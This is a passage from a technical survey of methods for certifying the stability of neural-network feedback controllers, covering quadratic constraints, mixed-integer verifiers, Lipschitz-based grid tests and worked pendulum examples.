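R_Vᵀ [AᵀPA − P, AᵀPB; BᵀPA, BᵀPB] R_V + R_φᵀ ΨᵀM(λ)Ψ R_φ ≺ 0,

where ≺ 0 means negative definite. The matrix R_V turns (x, w) into the state and control input, and R_φ turns it into the inputs and outputs of the units. Both contain only network weights, zeros and ones. Ψ holds the sector slopes, and M(λ) holds one weight λᵢ ≥ 0 per unit. Multiplying by (x, w) on both sides turns the first term into V(next) − V(x) and the second into a weighted sum of the sector products. For the true network every product is at least zero, so V(next) − V(x) must be negative.

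The sectors are valid only while the units' inputs stay in their assumed intervals. For each unit i of the first layer, with weights Wᵢ, equilibrium input v*ᵢ and largest allowed input v̄ᵢ, a second condition keeps the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1, again measured from the equilibrium, inside the right region:

[(v̄ᵢ − v*ᵢ)², Wᵢ; Wᵢᵀ, P] ⪰ 0,

where ⪰ 0 means positive semidefinite. Interval arithmetic supplies the ranges for the later layers.

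Both conditions are linear in P and λ, so a semidefinite programme, a convex optimisation problem over matrices, finds P and λ together without a training loop or binary variables. Yin and colleagues minimise the trace of P, which tends to make the ellipsoid large. They have to choose v̄ beforehand. A wide interval leaves room for a large ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, so they suggest trying a grid of values for v̄.

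A loop with one state and one unit shows the mechanism. Let x(t+1) = 1.2x − tanh(x) and V = x². The sector [0, 1] allows an output of 0, in which case V rises by 44%, so the proof fails. On |x| ≤ 2, the narrower sector with weight 1.6 gives

(1.2x − w)² − x² + 1.6(w − 0.482x)(x − w) ≈ −0.33x² − 0.03xw − 0.6w²,

which is negative unless x and w are both zero. The same argument works on any interval up to just under ±5, where tanh(x) = 0.2x. The region of attraction ends there too, so in this example the relaxation loses nothing.

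Nonlinear plants need more sectors. Yin and colleagues' pendulum has the same mass and length as the worked example, but friction of 0.5, a torque limit of 0.7 Nm and time steps of 0.02 s. They write sin θ as θ − (θ − sin θ) and treat the bracketed term as another uncertain unit, which lies in the sector [0, 0.087] for |θ| ≤ 0.73. They also use a sector for the torque limit. The controller has two layers of 32 tanh units, and the method certifies an ellipse around the upright position. The ellipse must stay within 0.73 rad, or 42 degrees, of upright because the sine's sector bound holds only there. The motor has enough torque to lift the pendulum from rest at any angle up to about 72 degrees, but that doesn't show whether this controller would do so.

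### Where the sectors are loose

For ReLU units, shrinking the interval may not help. If the kink is at the equilibrium, the slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, however short the interval. Sector bounds also apply to each unit separately, so they don't capture how the units' outputs are related.

If we replace tanh(x) in the example with max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.2x and converges quickly. But the sectors allow both ReLUs to output 0 at once, which would make the next state 1.2x. The matrix inequality therefore has no solution for any P or λ, so a method based on these sectors rejects this linear controller when it is written with two ReLUs.

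More precise constraints repair this. Call the outputs w₁ and w₂ and the inputs v₁ = x and v₂ = −x. A ReLU output is always either 0 or equal to the input, so wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) is exactly zero. It is also never negative and never below the input, so

w₁w₂ ≥ 0 and (w₁ − x)(w₂ + x) ≥ 0.

With the equalities, the change in V simplifies to 0.44x² − 1.4x(w₁ − w₂) − 2w₁w₂. The last constraint gives x(w₁ − w₂) ≥ x² − w₁w₂, so the change is at most −0.96x² − 0.6w₁w₂, and therefore at most −0.96x². The true change is 0.2²x² − x² = −0.96x², so the bound is exact.

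*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how far such tightening can go by describing every quadratic constraint that a layer of n ReLUs satisfies. Only the ReLU layer itself and its flipped version, −max(0, −v), satisfy them all. No quadratic constraint can separate these two functions, because a quadratic form has the same value at (v, w) and (−v, −w). This ambiguity is harmless with a linear plant and no offsets, because the flipped loop is then a mirror image of the original and is stable whenever the original is.

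Using the complete set takes a lot of computation because it involves 2ⁿ conditions, one for each on-off pattern of the n units, or about a million for 20 units. Each condition requires a matrix to be copositive, meaning that its quadratic form is non-negative on all vectors without negative entries, and this is hard to check. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore use a standard relaxation that gives a semidefinite programme again. In their small examples, this gives tighter bounds than earlier constraints. They also extend the description to leaky ReLU.

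Constraints that link a unit's values at different time steps can also make the analysis tighter. Yin and colleagues already offer such constraints for two successive steps, but these add one state per unit and lengthen the computation. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, derive constraints specifically for ReLU, over any chosen number of past steps. Their class contains the Zames-Falb constraints, the standard class for units with slopes between 0 and 1, and it proves stability in cases where the older ones fail, sometimes by a wide margin. The certificate is quadratic in the state and the stored past values. So far the result covers a linear system with a single ReLU, and the paper leaves whole layers to future work.

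*Data driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) describes semidefinite methods of this kind as still prominent. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) extends the approach from checking controllers to designing them, and acknowledges that the constraints make it conservative.

### Cutting planes with an exact verifier

*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) still uses a quadratic V, but without the relaxation. The plant is piecewise affine, with one affine rule (a mode) on each of finitely many polytopes, and the controller is a ReLU network.

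The learner collects counterexamples, each of which gives one linear inequality on P, as q > 0.905r did for the pendulum. It then proposes the analytic centre of the remaining set, the matrix that minimises

−Σ log(−ΔV(xⱼ, P)) − log det(I − P) − log det P,

where ΔV(xⱼ, P) is the change in V at the stored state xⱼ. The logarithms go to infinity at the edge of the set and push the proposal towards the middle, so the next counterexample cuts away a substantial part of what is left. With no counterexamples yet, the centre is P = ½I. For the pendulum that is the failed θ² + ω², up to a factor. If no matrix remains, the learner has proved that no quadratic Lyapunov function exists for the chosen region.

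The verifier maximises ΔV over the region. The big-M encoding represents the controller, and one further binary variable per mode selects the plant's affine rule. Because the objective is a difference of two quadratics, the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic programme (MIQP) that stays nonconvex even after relaxing the binary variables. The solver therefore has to split the ranges of continuous variables too, so an MIQP is generally harder to solve than an MILP with the same network.

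If the set of valid matrices P contains a ball of radius ε, the search ends after at most a constant times n³/ε² rounds. Nobody knows ε in advance, so the bound mainly guarantees that the search ends. For n = 2 and ε = 0.05, n³/ε² is 3,200, while the published searches took 5 to 10 rounds. If no valid P exists, the search may run forever.

The verifier leaves out a small box around 0. The closed loop is linear in this box, and its eigenvalues establish stability there. For the first example, the decrease of V inside the box can be checked more directly from the published numbers. On the box's edge, the smallest decrease the solver found was 7 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than the tolerance at which Dai and colleagues treat a maximum as zero. But when the loop is linear, ΔV is a quadratic form, here about −0.045x₁² − 0.301x₁x₂ − 0.536x₂². This is negative everywhere except at 0, so V decreases throughout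 the box away from the equilibrium.

### When no quadratic V exists

Some stable loops have no quadratic Lyapunov function at all. Let

f(x) = −2 max(0, x) + 0.25 max(0, −x).

Starting from 1, the state moves to −2, 0.5, −1 and 0.25, so its magnitude halves every two steps. Any quadratic V(x) = px² with p > 0 quadruples in the first step, so it cannot be a Lyapunov function for this system. The function V(x) = x² + f(x)², where f(x) is the next state, decreases from every nonzero state. Its values along this trajectory are 5, 4.25, 1.25, 1.06 and 0.31.

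Chen and colleagues generalise the quadratic Lyapunov function in their 2020 paper by applying a quadratic form to the pair (x, f(x)), where f is now the whole closed loop. Since f is piecewise affine, V is piecewise quadratic in x and can have as many pieces as f. P grows only to 2n × 2n, and V stays linear in P, so the same learner works. The verifier has to encode two steps of the loop instead of one.

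They tried both forms on two systems, each controlled by a ReLU network trained to imitate model predictive control (MPC), which plans a sequence of inputs at every step and applies only the first. One system is a linear double integrator, and its controller has three layers of 10 units. The other is a linearised pendulum that can lean against an elastic wall, and its controller has two layers of 20 units. The table gives the largest search region that succeeded, as a multiple of a reference polytope taken from the MPC controller.

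| System | Form of V | Search region | Rounds | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Quadratic | 0.89 | 10 | 9.8 s |
| Double integrator | Piecewise quadratic | 1.0 | 5 | 51.4 s |
| Pendulum with wall | Quadratic | 0.81 | 10 | 9.9 s |
| Pendulum with wall | Piecewise quadratic | 1.0 | 9 | 124.2 s |

The certified region is the largest sublevel set inside the search region, so it is smaller than you would expect from these factors. On both systems, the piecewise quadratic V gave a larger certified region but took 5 to 13 times as much solver time.

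For linear plants, Chen and colleagues also avoid the restriction imposed by the shape of the sublevel sets by projecting the network's output onto the inputs that keep the next state inside the polytope. Every trajectory that starts in the polytope then stays there, where the Lyapunov function decreases, so the whole polytope belongs to the region of attraction. For the double integrator, this took 5 rounds and 64 s. With a piecewise affine plant, the projection would be a mixed-integer problem, and the verifier could no longer encode it.

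### Plants that jump

The elastic wall's force starts at zero on contact, so the pendulum's two modes give the same next state at the border between them. Chen and colleagues assume this continuity in general. A preloaded spring would exert a fixed, nonzero force at first contact, so the next velocity would jump at the border. A system with such a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two states arbitrarily close together can have next states a fixed distance apart. Methods that need a Lipschitz constant therefore can't be applied to such plants.

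The mixed-integer encoding can still represent them, because it lists the polytopes and their affine rules without requiring the rules to match at shared borders. At a border the solver can choose either rule, so the verifier checks both possible next states. The stability proof also still holds. It requires a smallest drop in V on any closed shell around the equilibrium, which exists because there are finitely many closed pieces and the drop is continuous on each.

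### A plant known only up to an error

The third use of quadratic forms reaches beyond piecewise affine plants. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Region of Attraction for Nonlinear Systems*, start from a closed loop x(t+1) = f(x) that is only locally Lipschitz, and write it as

f(x) = Ax + f_NN(x) + w(x), with ‖w(x)‖∞ ≤ γ‖x‖∞ + δ.

A is a stable matrix, f_NN is a ReLU network trained on the remainder, and w is the error, measured like x by its largest component. Call the first two terms together f̂. The Lyapunov function of order k is

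V_k(x) = zᵀPz, with z = (x, f̂(x), f̂(f̂(x)), …) up to k predicted steps.

For k of 1 or more, this method's V is quadratic in the predicted states but piecewise quadratic in x, as in both published examples. Wu and colleagues describe the method as assuming a quadratic V, which is correct only for k = 0.

The learner is unchanged, except that each sample is now a pair of a state and an error. The verifier maximises V(f̂(x) + w) − V(x) over all states in the region and all errors within the bound, again as an MIQP. This is tighter than adding a margin of L·e to a finished proof, because the solver accounts for the effect of each error on V at each state. The termination bound becomes a constant times ((k + 1)n)³/ε².

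Because of the constant δ, the verifier has to leave out a neighbourhood of 0. The proof shows that trajectories end in the smallest sublevel set containing every state reachable in one step from that neighbourhood.

To find γ and δ, Chen and colleagues measure the error on a grid that has a point within ε of every state (this ε is unrelated to the ball of matrices). They pick γ′ and δ′ so that the bound holds at all grid points, and extend it to the states in between with Lipschitz constants, as Zhou and colleagues do. If L_w is the sum of the constants of f and of the model, a bound for the whole region is

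γ = γ′, δ = δ′ + (L_w + γ′)ε.

The experiments omit this correction and use the values from the grid directly, although the correction could be large. In the first example, ε is about 0.005, and one of the fitted bounds has γ′ = 0.035 and δ′ = 0.0004. If L_w were 5, the corrected δ would be 0.0256, more than sixty times as large. The certificates based on the uncorrected values hold for every system within the estimated error, but nobody has proved that the original systems are among them.

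That first example has two state variables and rational equations. Its network has three layers of 100 units, and with k = 1 the verifier uses two copies of it, which requires up to 600 binary variables. Chen and colleagues reduced this number by penalizing the weights during training, which leaves more units permanently on or off. With four error bounds combined, the search took 6 rounds and 748 s, and the certified region was close to the one they estimated from simulations. The search took 17 rounds and 3,162 s to reach a similar region with a single constant bound of 0.0288.

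The second example is a polynomial system with three state variables, discretised in steps of 0.1 s. With k = 2, the search succeeded after one round and 10 s. The sample set was empty, so the candidate was P = ½I, which makes V half the sum of the squared lengths of the present state and the next two predicted states. A better-chosen form of V can therefore remove the hard part of a search.

### Taking V from a controller already known to be stable

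Networks are often trained to imitate an MPC controller that is too slow for the hardware, and that controller usually has a stability proof already. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) uses the MPC controller as a baseline instead of searching for V. The plant is linear, and the baseline's output solves a convex quadratic programme. That programme's optimality conditions can be written as mixed-integer linear constraints, and so can a ReLU network.

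Their simpler test computes the largest difference between the network and a baseline controller over the region by solving an MILP. Their baseline for a power converter tolerates input disturbances of up to 0.1. A network with two layers of 50 units differed from it by at most 0.073, so the network's errors act as input disturbances within that tolerance. A linear controller takes over close to the equilibrium, and the two together give asymptotic stability.

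The second test uses the baseline's optimal planning cost, which is piecewise quadratic, as V and checks by MIQP whether V also decreases when the network is the controller. It needs no disturbance margin. On the same converter with an ordinary MPC baseline, another network differed from the baseline by as much as 0.24 on an input that ranges from 0 to 1, and V still decreased. The ellipsoid that Schwan and colleagues could then certify was very small, because their construction uses a conservative Lipschitz bound on the controller.

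Schwan and colleagues also compared the second test with an earlier method based on the size and Lipschitz constant of the controller error. For a double integrator, that method proves exponential convergence if the error stays below 0.0010 and its Lipschitz constant below 0.0436. None of the networks they trained met either limit, and the Lipschitz constants were generally too large by orders of magnitude. The MIQP proved asymptotic stability for most of these networks, including very small ones. It failed for some with a single layer of 8 to 12 units, which they attributed to chance in training.

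## Can stability be checked from sampled points and a Lipschitz constant?

MILP, MIQP and sector methods need the network's weights because they describe the network unit by unit. A simpler test evaluates the closed loop at grid points and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much it can change between them.

### The grid test

Write ΔV(x) = V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) for the change in V over one step. Suppose ΔV has Lipschitz constant L, and every state in the region lies within τ of a grid point. If

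ΔV(y) < −Lτ at every grid point y,

then V decreases at every state in the region. For any state x with nearest grid point y,

ΔV(x) ≤ ΔV(y) + L‖x − y‖ ≤ ΔV(y) + Lτ < 0.

The constants of V, f and π give a value for L. Between x and y, the controller's output changes by at most L_π‖x − y‖. If the largest component measures distance, the state and input together change by at most max(1, L_π)‖x − y‖. The next state changes by at most L_f times that, and V at the next state by at most L_V times that again. Adding the change in V at the present state gives

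L = L_V (L_f max(1, L_π) + 1).

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) instead measures distance by the sum of the absolute differences between components, which replaces max(1, L_π) with L_π + 1. In both versions, the Lipschitz constant L_V must also be valid at the next states, some of which may lie outside the region.

V and π can be any Lipschitz functions, including networks with tanh or other smooth units. The plant can be a black-box simulator, because the test only evaluates it.

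The test is sound if L is correct. Every V that truly decreases also passes, provided the region excludes a neighbourhood of the equilibrium and the grid is fine enough. On such a closed, bounded region the decrease has a positive minimum, and Lτ falls below that minimum as the grid is refined. A loose L therefore requires more grid points.

### What a product of constants misses

For the pendulum under u = −1.977θ − 0.976ω, L_f is 3.18 and L_π is 1.977 + 0.976 = 2.95. Their product bounds the closed loop's constant by 9.4. Putting the controller into the one-step map gives a much smaller figure:

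ω(t+1) = 0.981 sin θ − 2.636 θ − 0.435 ω.

The slope in θ is 0.981 cos θ − 2.636, and runs from −1.655 at upright to −3.617 with the pendulum hanging down. Adding 0.435 for ω gives a Lipschitz constant of 4.05 over all angles and 2.09 near the equilibrium. The next angle's constant is only 1.05, so it doesn't matter here. The torque limit doesn't matter either, because the torque is constant wherever the limit applies.

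The product is too large partly because it leaves out the cancellation between the plant and the controller. The plant alone keeps 0.867 of the velocity, and the controller subtracts 1.302 of it. The net effect is −0.435, but the absolute values add up to 2.168. The product also multiplies the plant's whole response by the controller's gain, although only the torque passes through the controller. Using separate constants for state and torque removes this second error and gives 1.848 + 1.333 × 2.953 = 5.79.

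The gap also depends on the norm. In the norm Berkenkamp and colleagues use, the product is 5.90 and the closed loop's own Lipschitz constant over all angles is 4.62.

### How many points the pendulum needs

The function W = √(10θ² + (ω + 1.2θ)²) is the square root of the V that passed the check by hand. W decreases wherever V does, and its Lipschitz constant is 3.85 everywhere, whereas the slope of V grows with distance from the equilibrium. On the box |θ|, |ω| ≤ 1, W decreases by at least 0.126r at any state where the larger of |θ| and |ω| is r. Because this guaranteed decrease is proportional to r, the grid must be ten times finer at r = 0.1 than at the edge of the box.

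The test fails near the equilibrium, however fine the grid. V is never negative, so it can't decrease by more than its current value, which is at most L_V‖x‖. The test requires a decrease of more than Lτ, so it fails at every grid point within Lτ/L_V of the equilibrium, which is 10.4τ with the product constant. The grid test therefore has to exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which needs a separate argument.

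The table shows roughly how many points the test needs if it leaves out the square |θ|, |ω| ≤ 0.1. The even grid uses the spacing for r = 0.1 everywhere. The graded grid uses cells whose size is proportional to r.

| Source of the constant | L for the change in W | Even grid | Graded grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of constants (9.4) | 40 | 10 million | 460,000 |
| Closed loop, all angles (4.05) | 19.5 | 2.4 million | 110,000 |
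| Closed loop, this box only (2.54) | 13.6 | 1.2 million | 54,000 |
| Slope of the change in W itself | 2.2 | 30,000 | 1,400 |

The last row improves so much on the first three because W at the next state and W at the present state mostly rise and fall together, so most of the slope cancels in their difference. The first three rows use the sum of the two Lipschitz constants, as if the two values always changed in opposite directions.

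Each halving of the excluded square's width quadruples the number of points in the even grid but adds only a fixed number to the graded grid, about 140,000 with the product constant.

The number of points needed depends most on n, the number of state variables. The smallest even grid in the table has about 175 points per axis, and the same density for a drone with six state variables would take 28 trillion points. Overestimating L also adds more points as n grows, since doubling L multiplies the number of points by 2ⁿ, or 64 for the drone. Grading the grid saves points near the equilibrium, but the total still grows exponentially with n.

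### Letting the grid adapt

Bobiti and Lazar (2016), in *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*, adapt the cell sizes to the test results. They start with one box that covers the whole region and test its centre. If the test fails, they halve the box along each of its n axes and test the resulting 2ⁿ boxes. The splitting stops at a minimum size. The boxes that pass form the verified set, even if others fail.

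Each box also gets its own bound in place of a single L. If F is the change under test and x_s the centre of the box, then

|F(x) − F(x_s)| ≤ a‖x − x_s‖ + b,

where a is the size of the gradient of F at x_s, and interval arithmetic supplies b from the second derivatives over the box. Since Bobiti and Lazar differentiate F as a whole, their bound benefits from the same cancellation as the last row of the table. In return they need a formula for f, twice differentiable on each piece, where the basic test needs only evaluations and a constant. On an example with two state variables they checked 2,012 points. Their earlier version, which used cubes instead of rectangles, had checked 3,191. The smallest boxes lay along the inner and outer edges of the verified set.

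They also allow V to rise temporarily, as long as it is lower after M steps than it started. The sum of V over M successive states is then a Lyapunov function. With V = x² and M = 2, the sum is x² + f(x)², which is the Lyapunov function found earlier for the loop that has no quadratic one.

The grid test is deterministic, but parts of the published certificates rest on weaker evidence. Near the equilibrium, Bobiti and Lazar use Matlab's optimiser fmincon to check a quadratic function from the linearised system. On a powertrain model, they also use fmincon for the boxes that failed the grid test. Because fmincon searches locally, it can miss the worst state, so its result isn't a proof.

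Bobiti and Lazar also treat plants with discontinuous dynamics, which have no Lipschitz constant. They enlarge the margin by the size of the jump at the sample, but this is not enough when the jump lies elsewhere in the box. Suppose F is −1 to the left of 0 and +1 to the right, and a box centred at −0.1 covers both sides. F has slope zero on each side and no jump at −0.1, so the test passes even though V rises everywhere to the right of 0. A sound version would evaluate every rule that applies anywhere in the box at the sample point.

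### When only data describe the plant

Berkenkamp and colleagues write f as a known model plus an unknown error, and assume that both are Lipschitz. They learn the error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty σ at every point. Let μ be the predicted next state. They assume a factor β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ of μ for all states and inputs at once. V at the true next state is then at most V(μ) + L_V βσ, and the test becomes

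V(μ) + L_V βσ < V(x) − Lτ.

If every grid point in a sublevel set of V passes the check, the paper's theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the set lies in the region of attraction. The nearest grid point to a state just inside the set may be just outside it, so a careful check also includes these outside points. Near the equilibrium, the method relies on an initial controller already known to be stable there.

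They tried this on a simulated pendulum whose prior model had too small a mass and no friction. The controller was a ReLU network with two layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements the certified region had grown and the controller performed much better, and the pendulum never fell during learning. But they set β = 2 because the value from the theory was too conservative. Their choice gives a high-probability statement for each state separately, so the theorem's guarantee for the whole region doesn't cover the experiment.

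Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, use the grid test with a neural V. They assume only that the closed loop is Lipschitz, and use its inputs and outputs rather than its equations. V is the squared length of the output of a network with three layers of 64 tanh units. The weights are structured so that the network maps only 0 to 0, which makes V positive everywhere except at the origin. The verifier goes through the grid points in order of increasing V to find the largest sublevel set that passes the test.

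On a pendulum with a linear controller and a torque limit, the certified set grew to cover most of the region of attraction estimated by simulation. It didn't grow steadily, because retraining sometimes broke the decrease condition near the equilibrium, where V is flat. To counter this, the loss gave violations a weight of 1,000 and divided each one by V(x), which makes states near the equilibrium count for more.

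The guarantee in Berkenkamp and colleagues' paper is probabilistic. Richards and colleagues' certificate is deterministic when the verifier can evaluate f itself and L is correct. Wu and colleagues describe both papers' guarantees as probabilistic, but for Richards and colleagues this applies only if a statistical model replaces the plant.

A certificate can also hold with certainty when the dynamics are unknown, provided the assumed Lipschitz bound is correct. In *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data*, Tacchi, Lian and Jones (2024) work in continuous time with a fixed set of measurements. They assume that the plant's rate of change has a Lipschitz constant of at most M. If the measured rate at xᵢ is fᵢ, the rate at x must then lie within M‖x − xᵢ‖ of fᵢ. Each measurement gives one such ball, and the rate lies where all the balls overlap. Tacchi and colleagues then search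 for a piecewise affine V that decreases for every plant consistent with the data, by solving a second-order cone programme, which is convex. They too assume that a small part of the region of attraction is already known.

### Random disturbances

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* covers plants with random dynamics, such as a drone in gusts of wind.

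In this 2021 paper, a neural network serves as a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. V may rise on some steps as long as it falls on average. For example, if each step multiplies the state x by 0.5 or 1.2 with equal chance, |x| rises half the time, but its expected value falls by 15% per step and the state converges to 0 with probability 1.

The grid test also works when the disturbances are random. If V at the next state has Lipschitz constant K for every possible disturbance, so does its average over the disturbances. The verifier therefore compares the expected value of V at the next state with V(x) − Lτ. It has to compute this expectation exactly or bound it from above, because an average over random draws would make the check itself uncertain. The check is then deterministic, and only the disturbances are random. In the guarantee of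 Berkenkamp and colleagues, by contrast, the plant is deterministic and the probability concerns whether the learned model is right.

### Where the constant comes from

A formula for the system gives a sound Lipschitz constant. On the box |θ| ≤ 1, cos θ lies between 0.54 and 1, which yields the closed-loop constant of 2.54 in the table. For a network, multiplying the constants of its layers is sound but often loose. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but its layers have constants 1 and 2, whose product is 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a conservative estimate for their controller network. Because L also appears in their training loss, training favours controllers with a smaller constant.

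The largest slope between measured points is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the function may be steeper away from those points. In the loop with the hidden tent, the largest slope of ΔV in the samples is 0.5. With τ = 0.05, the test then requires V to fall by more than 0.025, and every sample from 0.1 upwards passes despite the tent. The true constant of ΔV is 10.5, which raises the required fall to 0.525. The sample at 0.5 then fails, because V falls by only 0.25 there.

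## How does the mixed-integer method for Lipschitz dynamics work?

The grid test uses Lipschitz constants for the plant, the controller and V, although only the plant is hard to describe exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore bound only the plant f, enclosing it between two affine functions on each small box of states. The controller π and V are ReLU networks, which they encode exactly, as Dai and colleagues do. All the approximation error in the check comes from bounding f, and smaller boxes reduce it.

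They present this as the first sound verifier of neural Lyapunov functions for general Lipschitz dynamics in discrete time. Richards and colleagues' grid test also handles a neural V and Lipschitz dynamics, and is sound if its constant is correct. The claim to be first is stronger for learning a neural controller and a neural V together, because Richards and colleagues kept the controller fixed.

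### From boxes to a verdict

The check of the decrease condition has five steps.

1. Split the region into boxes, or cells.
2. On each cell, find affine functions f_lb and f_ub that lie below and above f, one pair for each component of the next state.
3. Encode π once and V twice, at the present state x and at the next state y.
4. Ask the solver for an x in the cell and a y between f_lb and f_ub with V(y) − V(x) ≥ −ζ. Here ζ is the fixed amount by which V must fall at each step outside a small box around the equilibrium.
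5. If no such pair exists, the decrease condition holds on the cell. If the solver returns a pair, evaluate the true f at x. If V really fails to fall by more than ζ, x is a counterexample for retraining. Otherwise, split the cell and check the parts.

The true next state always lies between f_lb and f_ub, so every real violation also solves the relaxed problem. If the relaxed problem has no solution, there is no violation. A solution may not be a real violation, however, because y may be a state that the plant can't reach from x. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki et al., 2021) calls such a result a spurious counterexample. The positivity check looks for a state with V(x) ≤ 0. It doesn't involve the plant, so all its counterexamples are real.

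Splitting eventually verifies any cell where V falls by at least ζ + m throughout, for some margin m > 0. If the two bounds on f are at most w apart, using them in place of f introduces an error of at most w, which can raise the computed value of V at the next state by at most L_V·w. The check therefore succeeds once L_V·w is below m. The number of splits needed depends on how quickly w shrinks with the cell.

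The networks need only the leaky ReLU encoding with c = 0. For a unit with input z, output w and binary variable a, the encoding's last constraint becomes w ≤ z − L(1 − a), where L < 0 is a lower bound on z. The paper by Wu and colleagues omits the z, apparently by mistake. Without it, the constraint would force w ≤ 0 whenever a = 1. This would exclude every state that switches a unit on, so the verifier could miss real violations. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, who build on the method, print a correct version.

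### Anchoring a Lipschitz bound at a corner

The general claim rests on the paper's Theorem B.1. Let g be one component of f, with Lipschitz constant λ, and let a cell consist of the states with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each coordinate i. Then, for every x in the cell,

g(l) − λ Σ(xᵢ − lᵢ) ≤ g(x) ≤ g(l) + λ Σ(xᵢ − lᵢ).

To prove the theorem, we move from the corner l to x one coordinate at a time. Step i moves a distance of xᵢ − lᵢ and stays inside the cell, so g changes by at most λ(xᵢ − lᵢ). Adding up the n steps gives |g(x) − g(l)| ≤ λ Σ(xᵢ − lᵢ), which is the claimed bound.

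The bounds use distances from the cell's lower corner l because xᵢ − lᵢ is never negative in the cell, so the bounds are affine in x. Using the centre c instead would halve the greatest distance but put |xᵢ − cᵢ| in the formula, which is not affine and would need more binary variables.

The theorem needs just one evaluation of f per cell and a valid λ, so it would work for a plant available only as a simulator. The drawback is that the bounds, which meet at the anchored corner, spread apart at a rate of 2λ along every coordinate.

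### The pendulum's sine on a box 0.1 wide

The pendulum map's only nonlinear term, 0.981 sin θ, rises from 0.4703 at θ = 0.5 to 0.5539 at θ = 0.6. The theorem bounds it by

0.4703 ± 0.981(θ − 0.5),

which at θ = 0.6 allows anything from 0.372 to 0.568, a gap of 0.196.

Using the shape of the curve gives much tighter bounds. The sine is concave between 0 and π, so the chord between two points on the curve lies below it and every tangent lies above it. The chord here is 0.4703 + 0.836(θ − 0.5), and the tangent with the same slope is only 0.00064 higher. On other cells of this width, the gap is at most 0.981 × 0.1²/8 ≈ 0.0012, provided the curve doesn't switch between concave and convex inside the cell.

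A Lipschitz constant only limits how steep the curve can be, so the bounds must allow for both a rise and a fall at the maximum rate. The gap between them is proportional to the cell's width h, a first-order error. The chord has the curve's average slope on the cell, so its error comes only from changes in the slope. This error is second-order, at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative. Halving h halves the gap between the Lipschitz bounds but cuts the bound on the chord's error to a quarter.

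The table gives the greatest gap between the bounds on the next angular velocity, for cells equally wide in θ, ω and u.

| Bounds | Cell 0.1 wide | Cell 0.05 wide |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem for the whole map, λ = 3.18 | 1.91 | 0.95 |
| The same with a separate slope for each variable | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Theorem for the sine only, other terms exact | 0.196 | 0.098 |
| Chord and parallel tangent for the sine only | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |

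The first row gives the theorem's result when λ is the only information about the plant. The constant 3.18 already adds up the slopes in the three variables, and the sum in the theorem then counts it three times. Bounding only the sine helps because the linear terms can then go into the programme exactly, but this requires the formula for f.

### A false alarm and its repair

The worked example can show the refinement step by hand. Keep the linear controller, write s = ω + 1.2θ as before, and take

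V = 4|θ| + |s|,

a ReLU network with four hidden units. With v standing for 0.981 sin θ, one step of the loop gives

θ(t+1) = 0.94θ + 0.05s
s(t+1) = v − 0.986θ − 0.375s

and therefore

V(next) − V ≤ −0.24|θ| + |v − 0.986θ| − 0.425|s|.

On the box |θ|, |ω| ≤ 1 the middle term is at most 0.161|θ|, so V falls at every state except 0.

The verifier now checks the cell 0.5 ≤ θ ≤ 0.6, −1 ≤ ω ≤ 1 using the Lipschitz bounds on the sine. At θ = 0.6 and s = 0, V is 2.4. The bounds allow v = 0.372, which would raise V to 2.475, so the solver reports a violation. The true v is 0.554, which lowers V to 2.294, so the reported violation is false. The verifier then splits the cell.

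Splitting the cell at θ = 0.55 and anchoring a new bound in each half leaves a gap of at most 0.098. V then falls by at least 0.01 throughout both halves, even for the worst v the bounds allow. With the chord and tangent, the original cell passes the check without being split.

Small angles need narrower cells because V falls by less there. If every cell is as wide as the proof allows, covering the angles from 0.1 to 1 takes about 22 cells with the Lipschitz bounds on the sine. With chords and tangents it takes two, from 0.1 to 0.85 and from 0.85 to 1. Every cell spans the whole range of ω because ω enters the plant linearly.

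### How the error order affects the number of cells

If a cell passes once its gap is below some tolerance δ, its width must be proportional to δ with a first-order bound and to √δ with a second-order bound. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, prove corresponding limits on the number of boxes for a continuous-time verifier that also splits boxes until the bounds are tight enough. With n state variables, the verifier needs at most a constant times (K/δ)ⁿ boxes if it uses a Lipschitz constant K, and at most a constant times (H/δ)^(n/2) if it uses the gradient at the centre of each box and a bound H on the second derivatives.

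For a system with six state variables, making the tolerance 100 times smaller multiplies the first limit by 10¹² and the second by 10⁶. These are worst-case limits, and each second-order bound takes longer to compute. Still, Wei and colleagues found that the search became intractable in practice when it used only the Lipschitz constant.

Their verifier splits every state variable because it bounds V as well as the plant. In the mixed-integer method, the solver handles V, π and the linear terms of f on cells of any size. Given the formula for f, the number of cells therefore depends mainly on how many variables appear in nonlinear terms, which is one for the pendulum. This advantage is lost if the theorem bounds the whole of f, because its gap also grows with the cell's width in the linear variables.

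### Functions of several variables

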